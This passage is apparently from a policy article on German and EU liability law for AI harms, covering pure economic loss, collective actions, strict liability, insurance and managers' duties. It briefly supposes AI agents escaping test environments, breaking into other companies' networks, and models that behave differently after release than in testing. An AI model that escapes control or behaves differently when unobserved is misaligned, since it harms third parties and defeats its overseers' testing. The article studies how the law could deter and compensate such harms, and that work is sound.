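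Under Recital 24 of the product liability directive, discrimination, violations of privacy and pure economic loss do not by themselves create a claim, so the applicant rejected by ten employers cannot sue the model's developer under it. German equal treatment law gives the applicant a claim against an employer, but only if there is some indication that the employer discriminated, and the company that made the hiring tool may hold the evidence. The withdrawn directive's disclosure rules were meant for this kind of case, so Voss's argument is strong here. It is weaker for injuries, where the new Act gives claimants much of the same help.

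### Ten thousand firms and 2,000 euros each

Suppose an attacker exploits a security failure in a model that runs inside an invoicing program. The program stops working for several days at 10,000 small firms, which costs each of them 2,000 euros in lost orders and overtime. The total damage is 20 million euros.

The new Product Liability Act does not help them. Only natural persons can claim under it, which excludes limited companies. A self-employed plumber is a natural person, but the Act does not cover pure economic loss, such as income lost without an injury or property damage. Even if the attacker had wiped the plumber's customer files, the plumber could not claim for them, because the Act does not cover data used professionally. The plumber could claim for a laptop if the failure had destroyed it and it was also used at home.

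German negligence law has a similar limit. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code protects health, property and certain other rights, but does not cover purely financial loss. The firms could argue under Section 823(2) that the developer had breached a law intended to protect them, namely Article 55 of the AI Act. The developer would answer that Article 55 protects the Union against systemic risks, not individual firms against lost orders. On that reading, the breadth of the interest a duty protects makes it harder for individual victims to rely on that duty.

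A claim for breach of contract is more promising, because each firm has a contract with the vendor of the invoicing program, and contract law covers pure economic loss. But the vendor may not have been at fault, and its contract terms may limit its liability for ordinary negligence. If the vendor owed 20 million euros, it might go bankrupt before it could recover the money from the model's developer.

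Even a firm with a good claim might not sue. In Germany the loser pays both sides' costs, within limits. If these costs come to 12,000 euros, most of it for an expert on the model's security, a firm with an 80 per cent chance of winning 2,000 euros can expect to lose 800 euros on average (0.8 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 12,000 = −800). It would need a chance of about 86 per cent to break even.

If all the firms instead shared the costs of a single 500,000-euro collective action, they would break even with about a 2.4 per cent chance of winning. Since October 2023, the Consumer Rights Enforcement Act (VDuG) has allowed consumer associations to sue for payment on behalf of many people. It treats firms with fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of up to two million euros as consumers, so the plumber could join. An association of plumbers, however, could not bring the case.

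The German medical technology association BVMed (2026) warns its members of a significant rise in such actions and of the added risk from litigation funders, who pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds. This may be overstated for cases like this one. The association that sues bears the costs if it loses, while any money it wins goes to the firms, and the VDuG limits a funder's share to 10 per cent. If only a tenth of the firms register, their claims are worth two million euros and the funder can earn at most 200,000. It would lose 500,000 euros if the case failed, so it needs about a 71 per cent chance of winning to break even.

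The VDuG also leaves the underlying law unchanged. It lets 10,000 firms prove the same security failure once, but their claims will still fail if the law does not compensate for their kind of loss.

### What the Greens specify and what they leave open

The Bundestag's summary reports a demand that providers and their executives be held accountable for serious incidents through "suitable liability rules" (*geeignete Haftungsregelungen*). Rebecca Lenhard said that anyone who causes damage must be liable for it, including the heads of the large AI companies. The summary does not specify whether they should be liable without fault, whether they must be insured, or which kinds of damage they should pay for.

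*Fault liability* requires the victim to show that the company was careless. Germany already has it, and its one advantage over the AI Act and product liability is that it applies whether or not a model is on the market. A manufacturer can escape product liability by showing that it never released the product. But if an escaped agent damages another company's servers, that company can argue that the developer sealed its test environment badly, even if the model was years from release. The victim then has to find out what happened inside the developer's laboratory, and without the withdrawn directive, the ordinary rules of evidence are little help.

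*Strict liability* removes the need to prove carelessness. The new Act imposes it only for defective products, while German law makes the keeper of a car liable for most injuries the car causes, even if it had no defect. A similar rule for operators of highly autonomous agents would apply even if an agent escaped from a test that the developer had prepared carefully. Germany could probably introduce such a rule, since the directive restricts national rules on defective products but leaves room for liability on other grounds. The rule would need a narrow definition of these agents, or it would also apply to a small firm that uses an agent to book appointments.

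Compulsory insurance addresses losses larger than a company's assets. Suppose a developer worth 5 billion euros runs a 1 per cent risk of causing 100 billion in damage, and could halve that risk for 200 million. That would reduce the expected damage by 500 million. But the developer can lose only its 5 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by just 25 million, and it has no financial reason to take the precaution. If it had to insure a further 20 billion and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the precaution would save it 125 million in total, still less than the 200 million cost. The cover would have to reach 35 billion for the developer to break even. Insurers also have no long record of such accidents from which to calculate a premium.

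The Bundestag took a first step in this direction in a resolution accompanying the new Act. It asked the government to examine compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of manufacturers from outside the Union, who are liable alongside the manufacturer. This matters for American AI developers, whose representative in Europe may be a small office with few assets. The resolution also asked the government to consider a privately financed compensation fund, which Methmann had suggested at the hearing, using the fund for insolvent travel companies as his model. A fund can pay victims when nobody else can, but if every developer contributes the same amount, careless developers have no reason to improve.

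Managers already have *personal duties*, but mainly towards their own company. If a board neglects security, the company can claim compensation from its members, but the injured customers usually cannot. Liability insurance covers much of the sum, although board members of a German stock corporation must bear at least a tenth of the damage themselves, up to a limit linked to their salary. The German rules on NIS-2 could serve as a model for AI, since they require managers to approve and supervise their company's cybersecurity measures. However, American law governs a Californian executive's duties to a Californian company. Personal liability can make managers more careful, but it compensates hardly anyone, because no manager could cover the losses of the 10,000 firms.

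For those firms, the form of liability matters less than the kinds of damage it covers. None of these four options would compensate them unless the Bundestag also made pure economic loss recoverable. The law limits such claims for good reason, because a failure in one widely used model could cost millions of businesses a little each and also cause losses for their customers and suppliers, with no obvious limit to who could claim. The Greens could restrict such claims to serious incidents and to direct users of the faulty product, which would include the 10,000 firms but not their customers.

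### Risks that regulators cannot see

The best argument for liability is that developers know more about their models than the AI Office does. A regulator can only require precautions it has thought of, and a company that follows the rules has little reason to look further. Having to pay for whatever goes wrong gives the company a reason to search for dangers that no official has listed, and it can choose the cheapest way to prevent them without waiting for the Commission to update a guideline.

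The new Act partly undermines this argument, because a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have detected the defect given the objective state of science and technology at the time. This does not protect a developer that failed to look, since the test does not depend on what the company itself knew. But it may well protect one whose model was harmless in every available test and behaved differently after release, which is the kind of risk that regulators are least able to see.

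Germany already denies this defence to manufacturers of approved products containing genetically modified organisms if the defect results from the genetic engineering. The directive allows further exceptions for particular groups of products where the public interest justifies them, so the Bundestag could consider one for the most capable AI models. This would be a more precise demand than "suitable liability rules", and companies that release a model despite uncertainty about its safety would bear the financial risk.

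The main objection is that compensation comes too late for a catastrophe. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, the developer would be bankrupt long before a court heard the case, and no payment could undo the deaths. Supporters can reply that liability is meant to prevent harm by making developers fear having to pay damages. But as the insurance example shows, this deterrent extends only as far as the company's assets and insurance, so it is weakest where the possible damage is greatest. For dangers on this scale, the Commission's power to order precautions or keep a model off the market matters more.

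Liability can still help if smaller failures have the same causes as large ones. A developer that has to pay damages each time an agent breaks into another company's network will improve its test environments, which also reduces the risk of something worse. The American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages when a company narrowly avoided a disaster too large to insure. German courts award damages to compensate, not to punish, so this would require a fundamental change in the law. If escaped agents did no damage, nobody would have a claim.
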